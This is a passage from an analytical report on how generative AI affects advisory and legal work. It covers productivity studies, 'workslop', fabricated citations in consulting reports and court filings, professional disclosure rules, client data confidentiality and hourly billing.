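METR's later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task, with eight hours of active work to make a program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Every group used AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working without it. But it shows that a result from early 2025 is a poor guide to what today's tools do on a task like this, where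 the person can check progress by timing the program.

### Three times faster, but how much more valuable?

With trials getting harder to run, METR instead surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. Median estimates of how many times more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded.

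METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could see the published output of two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more likely to reply. Workers may also have reasons to exaggerate to their employers. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are lying about how much AI has helped them.

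Gains in speed and gains in value differ because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, with or without AI. A document takes an hour. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. For the work the engineer did before AI, the productivity gain is 67%. With AI, the engineer makes five times as many code changes, and a day's work would take 24 hours by hand, so the gain on that work is 200%. If the engineer needs documents and code in balance, METR estimates that value rises by 124%.

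The 200% figure comes from people estimating how long today's work would have taken without AI. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", work that people do only because AI has made it quick. A consultant might add a forty-page appendix on Polish building rules to the heat-pump report because a model can write one in ten minutes. Writing it by hand would have taken a week, so the estimate counts a week as saved, even though somebody has to check the appendix and the client may never open it.

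### Who does the checking?

The formula assumes that the person who uses the model also does the checking, but inside a firm that person can leave it to someone else. *Workslop* is the usual name for AI-made work that looks finished but doesn't help the person who receives it, such as a polished report that makes no sense.

According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees in September 2025. Forty per cent said they had received workslop in the previous month. It came most often from colleagues at the same level, but 18% came from people who reported to the recipient. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) cites a global survey in which 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its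 output without evaluating it.

Both figures need some discounting. Recipients decided what counted as workslop and whether AI had produced it, and people were already writing useless reports long before 2022. The 66% also includes anyone who has pasted in an unchecked email even once. Herrera (2026), in *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside*, reports an argument that such work leads to "knowledge decay", in which poor documents feed into later decisions. This is plausible, but a survey of recipients can't show whether it happens.

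Shifting the checking to senior staff would be expensive in an advisory firm, because their time costs more. Suppose a junior at €100 an hour saves three hours by letting a model write a section, and the partner, at €250 an hour, needs two extra hours to find out what is wrong with it. The junior's saved time is worth €300, but the partner's extra time costs €500, so the firm loses €200. If the firm tracks only how fast juniors deliver drafts, it will count this as an improvement.

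Software firms seem to have met this problem already. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains up to May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. Faros sells tools for monitoring such problems, so it has a reason to draw attention to them, but its data come from logs rather than opinions.

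### From laboratories to firms

Gains also tend to be smaller outside the laboratory. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity published between 2022 and 2025. AI raised productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory studies, a large effect, but by only 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, neither clearly different from zero. Laboratory tasks are short and well defined, and the results don't have to fit into years of existing code. The BCG and law-school trials shared these conditions, so their gains probably overstate what a firm would see.

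Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into its office software, to a random half of more than 6,000 office workers at dozens of large firms and followed them for six months. Those who used it spent less time on email and finished documents somewhat faster, but they spent about as much time in meetings as before. People can change how they handle email on their own, but shortening meetings requires everyone to agree. The researchers, several of them from Microsoft, tracked activity in the software, so they could measure how people spent their time but not whether their work improved.

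The best data on hours and pay come from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, legal professionals and financial advisers. They linked the answers to official records and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared. They found no difference in earnings or recorded hours, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains.

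Most users (85%) said they had moved the time they saved to other tasks. Some of these were new tasks that chatbots had created, such as reviewing the quality of chatbot output. The time saved was modest, averaging 3% of working hours in an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), or a little over an hour of a 37-hour Danish working week.

Productivity can rise while hours and pay stay the same. A salaried lawyer who finishes a contract early and starts on another file works the same hours for the same pay, but the firm gets more done. Humlum and Vestergaard could not check whether this happened, because their financial data on firms ended in 2022. They do cite a survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which firms had widely adopted generative AI but saw little effect on revenue per worker. Humlum and Vestergaard's own records stop in December 2024, before AI agents became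 common.

### More code than software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows the gains from AI tools from task to product. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete lines of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

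However, the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of software releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the economists found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), estimated from data up to 2024 that AI wrote 29% of US programmers' Python functions but raised their output by just 3.6%, with the gains going to experienced programmers. The two studies cover different people and generations of tools, so the difference between 3.6% and 180% does not measure progress. In both, AI's share of the writing was much larger than its effect on final output.

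Demirer, Musolff and Yang attribute this to weak links. A release needs someone to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade users to install it. AI sped up writing the code, but the human work on these other steps then limited releases. The economists estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

A simple model shows how strict this limit is. Suppose output depends equally on writing and on everything else, with an elasticity of 0.25, and AI multiplies the writing by 2.8 (a rise of 180%). Output then becomes

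(0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5 × 1⁻³)^(−1/3) = 1.24 times as large,

a rise of 24%. Even an unlimited supply of writing would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases. METR (2026) raised the same issue about researchers who produce eight times as much code, whose extra value depends on how much their other work matters and whether the code can stand in for it.

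The heat-pump study also has steps that limit how much time a model can save. A model can draft the market report in an afternoon, but the installers will still call back when they have time, and the board meets in March. If the client can't decide any sooner, the only benefit of the faster draft is the hours it frees, and the firm gains from those only if someone spends them on work that another client will pay for.

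Timing may also explain part of the gap. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the Danish results to the early years of the computer, when the economist Robert Solow joked that it was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Firms first have to train staff, set up oversight and develop new routines, and the benefits can take years to arrive. This may well be true of AI, but it gives little help to a firm deciding now, because the firm can't yet tell whether the benefits will come later or never.

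Anthropic already seems to be getting large gains. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

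Even at the lower end, this is an example of AI speeding up a whole organisation's output. But METR measured progress mostly on tasks with clear answers, and a developer can run a new model on such tasks overnight to see whether a change worked. The closest equivalents in an advisory firm are reconciling a ledger or computing a tax bill, where a second calculation quickly exposes a mistake in the first.

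## What errors have reached clients, courts and the public?

Since mid-2025, outsiders have found false references in documents from Accenture and all of the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Two were reports that governments paid Deloitte to write, and Deloitte admitted using a language model in both. Most of the others were marketing documents, and outsiders inferred from the errors that their authors had used one.

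### Two reports that governments paid for

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. The contract was worth A$440,000, and Deloitte's 237-page final report was dated 4 July 2025. ETSII-UPM's *When AI «hallucinates»* reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in it. Deloitte had cited academic works that do not exist and invented a quotation from a federal court judgment. Rudge complained that Deloitte had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read.

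The *Australian Financial Review* broke the story on 22 August. The finance department, which oversees government spending, later told senators that it had learned of the errors from the press. In the corrected version of its report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a letter on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. It refunded A$97,587, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), and so kept 78% of the fee. A professional standards scheme limits the firm's liability, according to the letter's footer.

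DEWR (2025) described the first revision as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, so the review prompted by the scandal had missed some errors.

Deloitte and the department both maintained that the findings stood. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of the newspaper's story, quotes a critic who replied that nobody could trust the recommendations because an AI had done the core analysis. Both sides have a point. Deloitte was mainly examining a computer system and its rules, and an invented book does not make that examination wrong. A false court quotation is more serious, because the report is about a system that penalises people. And if Deloitte could delete the references without changing any finding, the references had never supported the findings, which was Rudge's complaint.

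Deloitte's other report, which advised Newfoundland and Labrador on its shortage of nurses and doctors, cost the Canadian province nearly C$1.6 million. The province released the 526-page document in May 2025. That November, the local news outlet *The Independent* revealed that the report cited made-up papers, some under the names of real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). One of these papers listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as an author, but she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors.

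Deloitte Canada stood by its recommendations. It said it had used AI only to support "a small number of research citations", not to write the report. That defence is weaker here, because Deloitte drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from the invented papers. By late November 2025 neither side had announced a refund.

### Papers that firms published to win work

KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report with case studies of companies using AI agents, in October 2025. The following June, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, checked the report's 45 references. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five were accurate, 28 pointed to a real source but altered its title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to trace.

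GPTZero also compared the case studies with the sources it could trace. It found that 12 sources supported KPMG's claims, seven supported them in part and 14 did not. One case study cited a 2019 press release for a Japanese railway's use of AI agents, which did not go on sale until years later. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that KPMG had misdescribed their use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). KPMG withdrew the report and said it was reviewing what had happened (City AM, *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*). A month earlier, EY had withdrawn a study of loyalty programmes that contained apparently invented footnotes.

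The UBS case study shows why confirming that a source exists isn't enough. KPMG's reference gave the correct title of a real article about the bank's use of Microsoft's AI, but the article did not describe AI agents. A junior who only looked up the title would have missed the error.

In July 2026 GPTZero examined four reports from PwC Middle East, which The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes as designed to attract consulting work. In one, PwC claimed that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using its "Citizen Pulse" system, but GPTZero found no evidence of this in the sources. It concluded that PwC appeared to have hallucinated an entire product. This slightly overstates the case, since GPTZero itself found that PwC Australia had once run surveys under the same name.

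Another PwC report put the number of public charging points for electric cars in China at 13 million. The figure in the source is 3.58 million, and according to GPTZero, the larger number probably came from data on car sales. This mistake could do more damage than an invented citation, because a client planning a charging network might put the number straight into a spreadsheet.

Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*, reports that a web address in one PwC footnote still carried a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT. The tag is good evidence that somebody searched with the chatbot. It doesn't prove that the chatbot wrote the report, because a careful researcher who found the page through ChatGPT and then read it would have left the same tag.

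In November 2026 GPTZero flagged 15 of the 89 citations in an agriculture paper that Accenture's African arm had produced with IE University in Spain. *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (Tech Times UK, 2026) includes in its total citations from two papers by Accenture researchers that were not official company publications. The agriculture paper credited AI with detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1% accuracy, but GPTZero said the study it cited was about Africa. Accenture blamed human error, said it had found no evidence of AI hallucinations and declined to explain how it knew.

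| Document | Kind of work | Use of AI | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | Paid, A$440,000 | Admitted | Refund of A$97,587, apology, two corrections |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Paid, nearly C$1.6 million | Admitted for some citations | Corrections promised |
| KPMG, AI agents | Marketing | Inferred | Withdrawn |
| PwC Middle East, four reports | Marketing | Inferred, with a ChatGPT tag in one link | Statement on quality control |
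| Accenture and IE University | Policy paper | Inferred, and Accenture denies finding evidence of it | Correction promised |

GPTZero profits from this kind of exposure and ends its investigations by inviting readers to try its product. It says its citation checker catches 99 of every 100 flawed references but also flags some sound ones. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 references are invented and the tool wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It would then flag about 20 invented references and 49 real ones, so only 29% of the flagged references would be invented.

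GPTZero says it checks flagged citations by hand, and the *Financial Times* verified the KPMG and PwC findings, so the errors are well established. Their cause is less certain, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) still lists the extent of AI involvement at KPMG as unconfirmed.

### Courts

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against deepfakes in elections, the state submitted a sworn expert declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The plaintiffs discovered that it cited two articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock said he had drafted it with GPT-4o's help and that the model had probably filled in places he had marked for citations.

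In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the expert's whole declaration and refused to let Minnesota file a corrected one. She reasoned that the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court, even if the mistakes were innocent and his underlying points accurate. Deloitte, by contrast, kept most of its fee after similar mistakes.

Large law firms have made such errors too. City AM reports that the US firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a judge in April 2026 for a filing with several hallucinations. A High Court judge in London criticised Pinsent Masons after one of its lawyers submitted AI-generated letters containing false legal information.

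The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It passed 500 cases in late 2025, when he was adding several a day. At three a day, it would have grown by about 1,000 cases in the year since. Many entries involve people who represented themselves, so the total isn't a count of professional failures. The database also covers only fabrications a judge noticed and wrote about.

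### How an invented source gets past review

Models format references correctly, and consultancies make them harder to check by leaving out authors and web addresses. KPMG's endnotes usually gave only a title, publisher and year, so GPTZero's staff had to search for each source and gave up on 12.

Adding reviewers helps only if somebody takes responsibility for the sources. If each of four reviewers had a 30% chance of looking up an invented reference, all four would miss it

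0.7⁴ = 24% of the time.

Reviewers will miss invented citations every time if each assumes that the author checked the references. Something like this seems to happen in academic peer review. GPTZero scanned 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found at least one obviously invented citation in 50 of them. Three to five experts had already reviewed each paper, and most had missed the fakes.

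Deadlines probably play a part too, although basic checks are quick. Confirming that Accenture's 89 references exist would take about seven and a half hours at five minutes each. Reading enough of each source to see whether it supports the claim might take 20 minutes, or 30 hours in all. A team short of time will probably skip the second check, the one needed to catch the UBS and cocoa errors.

Senior reviewers tend to read for argument and style, which are what models do best. A partner skimming a draft before a deadline can accept a polished mistake as easily as the BCG graders did. The invented sources also tend to agree with the surrounding text, so nothing in the argument looks out of place.

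GPTZero caught most of these errors by looking up the sources, and opposing lawyers caught Hancock's. Personal knowledge helped in some cases. Rudge knew his colleagues' work, Tomblin Murphy could confirm that her supposed paper did not exist, and UBS could dispute what KPMG had written about it. Naddaf and Quill's *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* describes how a Google Scholar alert led the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac to a dental journal's garbled reference to his own work. But no outsider would recognise a mistake in the heat-pump company's expected share of Polish buyers. Invented citations are therefore probably overrepresented among known errors, and bad estimates or missing alternatives underrepresented.

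Errors in published papers can also spread. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated claims from KPMG's report, and ChatGPT and Gemini have cited the report. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls these "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. A consultant who asks a chatbot for examples of companies using AI agents could repeat KPMG's error and cite a real KPMG report as the source.

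### How common are such errors?

These cases prove that large firms' reviews can fail badly, but they can't tell a client how often. Nobody knows how many sound reports consultants have written with the same tools, or how many of their unaided reports would survive a check of every footnote. Research papers offer the nearest thing to a rate, because somebody has counted the total:

- GPTZero found confirmed inventions in 51 of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, or about 1%.
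- A study in *The Lancet* found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers, a rate 12 times higher in early 2026 than in 2023, according to Raconteur.
- Raconteur also mentions a study that classed 2% of all citations on the Social Science Research Network, a site for unpublished papers, as hallucinated.

The *Lancet* figures imply a rate of about 5 in 10,000 papers in 2023. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain a 12-fold rise in three years, so the rise is good evidence that models cause many of the invented citations. It is weaker evidence that they cause ordinary citation errors, which Naddaf and Quill note were common before AI. The computer scientist Toby Murray, quoted in Tech Times UK, points out that automatic citation tools such as Google Scholar also make such errors.

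Consulting reports could have a higher error rate than journals, since nobody outside the firm reviews them before publication, or a lower one, since firms have more money for checking. A firm could find out by auditing a random sample of its own reports from before and after it adopted language models.

A report can contain invented citations even if a person wrote the text. Fortune (2026) reports GPTZero's estimate that only around half of the papers with hallucinated citations were likely AI-generated or involved heavy AI use. Deloitte Canada may therefore have been right that no model wrote its report, but a client who relied on the sources could still have been misled.

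### What firms, courts and insurers have changed

The firms' public responses have mostly restated existing rules. KPMG said it expected staff to follow its guidelines on human oversight and to verify sources, and PwC answered questions about its reports with a statement on its quality control, according to TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations*. Enforcement was the weak point, as it was in emlyon's survey, where few consultants worked in teams with enforced verification standards.

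*Detecting AI Mistakes Before They Reach the Client* (Rossignol and Luo) describes a McKinsey project with MIT to build an automatic hallucination detector that works alongside human reviewers. Such a tool can compare a claim with its source document, a check that people skip when they are tired.

Courts have raised the penalties. In June 2025 the High Court in England warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk contempt proceedings or referral to the police. A month later, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, because she thought fines were not deterring anyone. Some judges also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI.

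Insurers worry about many claims at once. Suppose 1,000 advisory firms each have a 1% chance in a given year of a €1 million claim over a bad report. The insurer expects to pay

1,000 × 0.01 × €1 million = €10 million.

If the firms' mistakes are unrelated, the bill will almost never exceed €20 million. But if all the firms rely on the same model, a single flaw could affect them all, with a 1% chance of a €1 billion bill. The average bill is still €10 million, but a €1 billion bill might bankrupt the insurer.

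In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims involving any actual or alleged use of AI, while AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London, by contrast, began in 2025 to cover losses from faulty chatbots through a start-up called Armilla.

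Such an exclusion would weaken the argument that clients are equally protected whatever tool the adviser uses. A client can still sue, but a two-partner firm without insurance cover may be unable to pay. Advisers who use models should therefore read their own policy before relying on it, and a client with a lot at stake can reasonably ask to see it.

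## Must the client be told, and who should keep the time saved?

Clients need to know that an adviser used AI before they can ask whether the adviser's insurance covers it. Few professional bodies require members to disclose every use of a language model. The usual test for disclosure is whether the use affects the client's decisions, confidential information or bill, which leaves a lot to the adviser's discretion.

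### What the professional rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA) explained how its model rules apply to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024). The opinion doesn't bind lawyers directly, since each US state sets its own rules, but it is the standard reference. The Alabama State Bar cites it in *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* and adds that AI creates no new ethical duties for lawyers.

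The ABA expects lawyers to understand what a tool can and can't do, and to check its output as closely as the task demands. A lawyer who has a model summarise a thousand contracts, for example, need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set found the summaries accurate. Winders, who thinks proper verification means redoing the research, would hardly accept that. The ABA doesn't specify a sample size, and it matters. If a test on 50 contracts turns up no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about

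3 / 50 = 6%

(the usual 95% limit), so 60 of the thousand summaries might be wrong.

If a client asks about AI, the lawyer must answer. The lawyer must also bring it up without being asked if a model's output, such as an estimate of the client's chances in court, will influence a significant decision, or if using AI affects the fee. Before entering information about the case into a tool that learns from its users, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough.

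Some states are writing these ideas into their rules. Under the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the duty to keep a client informed would cover the lawyer's use of AI throughout the case. How much the lawyer had to say would depend on the risks, the novelty of the technology and the client's sophistication. The second round of public comment closed on 6 August. New York's bar approved *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October, with separate guidelines for agents and for tools that record conversations.

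In England, the Bar Council's *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence software* (2024, last reviewed November 2025) applies the same standard to barristers whether they use ChatGPT or a specialised legal tool. It is not formal regulatory guidance, though the Bar Council says it reflects current professional expectations. The document cites the *Ayinde* case, in which a barrister's pleadings contained five invented citations and claimed that a council "must" do something that the statute says it "may" do. The lawyers denied using AI, but the judge still ordered them to pay costs and referred them to their regulators.

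ICAEW's *Don't let AI tools land you in hot water* (2024), written for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls honesty about generative AI essential, especially when it has supported research or analysis for a client. The CLSB, which regulates costs lawyers (specialists in legal fees), gives an example in *A member of your team uses ChatGPT to write a summary*. A junior skim-reads ChatGPT's draft and sends it to his supervisor without checking the sources. The CLSB wants the supervisor to find out whether client information went into the chatbot and to consider what to tell the client.

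Surveyors have the most demanding rules of these professions. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors published *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Surveying Practice* in 2025, which took effect on 9 March 2026. If AI output materially affects a service, the firm must tell the client in writing beforehand when and why it will use AI. Surveyors must also record why they consider the output reliable.

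Management consultants have no equivalent, because anyone can sell management advice and no regulator can stop them. The Chartered Management Institute binds its members to a code of conduct, but consultants don't have to join. Wylie's article, which the institute published, offers only advice on telling clients about AI. In it, Webster suggests that consultants consider telling clients when AI output has a material effect on the work, or when the client is dealing with an AI directly. If the heat-pump consultants aren't members and they let a model choose the 5% share of buyers without telling the client, the client can rely only on its contract and the general law against misleading people.

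### What happens to the client's data

If a consultant on the heat-pump study pastes the installer interviews into a personal chatbot account, the text goes to the provider's servers and stays in the account's history until the consultant deletes it. The provider usually keeps it for up to 30 days after that. Under typical consumer terms, the provider may train new models on the text unless the consultant has switched this off, and its staff may read conversations that its safety systems flag.

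A provider sometimes has to keep conversations for longer than it normally would. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a US judge ordered the company to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer accounts for more than four months. OpenAI said the order did not cover enterprise accounts or business customers with a no-retention agreement.

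ICAEW exaggerates when it warns that client data entered into ChatGPT is "essentially" in the public domain. Models rarely repeat a passage that appeared only once in their training text, and strangers can't look up each other's chats. But an adviser who gives the data to an outsider without permission has broken a promise, even if nobody reads it.

People who use a consumer account can also lose legal protection. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York let prosecutors see documents that a defendant had prepared with Claude and then sent to his lawyers. One reason was that the chatbot's terms gave him no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. He had used it on his own initiative, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a lawyer uses a business account.

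A business account mainly changes the contract. The provider normally agrees not to train on the customer's data, and under European and UK privacy law it may process personal data only on the customer's instructions. With a no-retention agreement, the provider also discards the request and the answer once the model has replied, though there are exceptions, such as when the law requires it to keep data. The interviews still leave the consultancy. Some features, such as stored files, can't work without retention, and a web search may pass part of the request to another company.

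The State Bar of California has proposed a sensible test under which a lawyer would "reveal" confidential information by exposing it to an AI tool if this creates a substantial risk that the information will be used in ways that conflict with the duty of confidentiality. Lawyers would have to consider whether the provider keeps the data or trains on it, how it protects the data, and who might get access. Pasting the interviews into a consumer account that allows training would probably fail this test, while using an account that keeps no data would probably pass.

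The Bar Council goes further and tells barristers never to enter personal data, suggesting they use artificial data instead. The consultant could replace the installers' names with numbers, though a Polish reader might still recognise the only wholesaler in a small town. The ABA warns that even a tool for internal use can carry one client's secrets into work for another, so a consultancy that advises two rival heat-pump makers has to stop its model from searching one's files while working for the other.

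### Machine-generated evidence in US courts

Expert witnesses are the professionals least able to hide their use of AI, because the other side's lawyers can question them about their methods. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and it already covers experts who use AI. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the gap concerns AI output that a party presents without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues, in an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

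The committee's proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability tests of Rule 702 to such evidence. In public comments, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar said the problem was already occurring, a few others saw no problem yet, and most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee put the proposal on hold and redrafted it. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI reliably produced the evidence, and it would require reasonable notice to the other side.

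The Standing Committee, which oversees the rules, sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. A consultant who testifies about damages still has to show that any model they relied on was reliable.

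### What clients ask for

Many large clients set their own conditions. Winders reviews all the guidelines that clients send his firm, Carlton Fields, which bars models from research and advocacy. There are hundreds of sets, and he says the overwhelming majority require a firm that wants to use generative AI to name the product, get written permission and justify the use. The firm must also describe human supervision, estimate the client's savings and accept responsibility if something goes wrong.

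Winders thinks that many of these clients distrust the tools as much as he does. He may be right, but a client who only distrusted the tools would forbid them. Asking for an estimate of the savings suggests that clients also expect a share. Winders describes one firm and is arguing for its policy. Its clients are companies large enough to write guidelines, so we can learn little from his account about a family that hires a lawyer to handle a will.

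Governments have also begun to ask suppliers about AI. The UK Cabinet Office's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024) gives departments optional questions for bidders, such as whether they wrote the bid with AI and whether AI is part of the service. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses on suppliers' use of AI, including use by consultants. These clauses protect an agency only if it includes them in its contracts and enforces them. In the Australian review for which Deloitte later gave a partial refund, only the corrected version mentioned that a language model had been used.

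### Does disclosure cost trust?

Advisers have a selfish reason not to tell clients that they used AI, since experiments suggest that disclosure reduces trust. In 13 experiments for *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann asked participants how much they trusted people or organisations that did or did not disclose using AI. Disclosure lowered trust by 16% for a professor who graded with AI, 18% for a firm that advertised with it and 20% for a graphic designer. Trust still fell when the disclosure was reworded or made compulsory. The drop was smaller among participants who liked technology, but it did not disappear.

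Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found something similar in four experiments with 4,439 people, reported in *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025). Participants judged employees who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring exercise, managers who rarely used AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it daily, but managers who used it often tended to prefer that candidate. The penalty was also smaller when AI was clearly useful for the task.

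Clients may be wrong to mark down work done with AI. Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, had 1,970 people rate the same human-written news article with different statements about whether the author had used AI. The raters gave it lower marks when told that AI had helped. A client who reacts this way to a sound report could reject good advice.

The evidence closest to expert advice comes from medicine. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for doctors. Participants rated doctors whose advertisements mentioned AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even if the doctors used it only for administration. The differences were a few tenths of a point on a five-point scale. The effect may well be smaller for a client who has worked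 with the same tax adviser for ten years, since the participants were judging strangers from an advertisement.

Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust when someone else exposes the use of AI than when the user admits it. That gives advisers a reason to be open, but perhaps not a strong enough one. If admitting it costs *D* in trust and exposure costs *E*, silence pays on average whenever the chance of exposure is below *D / E*. Say disclosure costs 20 points and exposure 30. Then silence pays unless the chance of exposure is above

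20 / 30 = 67%.

Most clients will never find out that their adviser used a language model, so advisers who disclose it lose business to those who don't. This is a good argument for binding rules like the surveyors'. If every firm has to disclose, clients can't leave one that does for one that stays silent.

The argument against telling clients is that advisers have never told them which junior wrote which page, or which spreadsheet they used. I think this is right for spelling, formatting and a first search for sources. It fails when the client believes they are paying for a particular person's judgement and a model supplied it. In the heat-pump study, the client needs to know if a model chose the 5%, but not that a model shortened the slides.

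A client learns almost nothing from a general notice that the firm "may use AI", and the notice could even shift the blame for errors onto the client. More usefully, the heat-pump consultancy could state in its proposal that a model will summarise the interviews in a no-retention account, that an analyst will open every source in the final report, and that the partner will estimate the market share. The client can object to any of this before signing and hold the firm to it afterwards.

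### Ten hours of work done in six

A lawyer who charges €250 an hour earns €2,500 from a contract that takes 10 hours. If a model cuts the job to 6 hours, including checking, an honest hourly bill is €1,500. In the ABA's example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving a tool the information for a pleading may bill for those 15 minutes and for reviewing the draft, but not for the time the tool saved.

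New York's bar has told lawyers that they can't bill for time saved by AI or for time spent learning a new AI tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. The ABA lets lawyers bill for learning a particular tool when the client asks them to use it.

The lawyer loses the €1,000 only if no other client pays for the four saved hours. A busy lawyer spends them on paid work for another client and earns as much as before, while a lawyer short of work would have to raise the hourly rate to €417 to break even. Hourly billing therefore passes the whole saving to the client, but it gives a firm short of work a reason to avoid the tool or work slowly.

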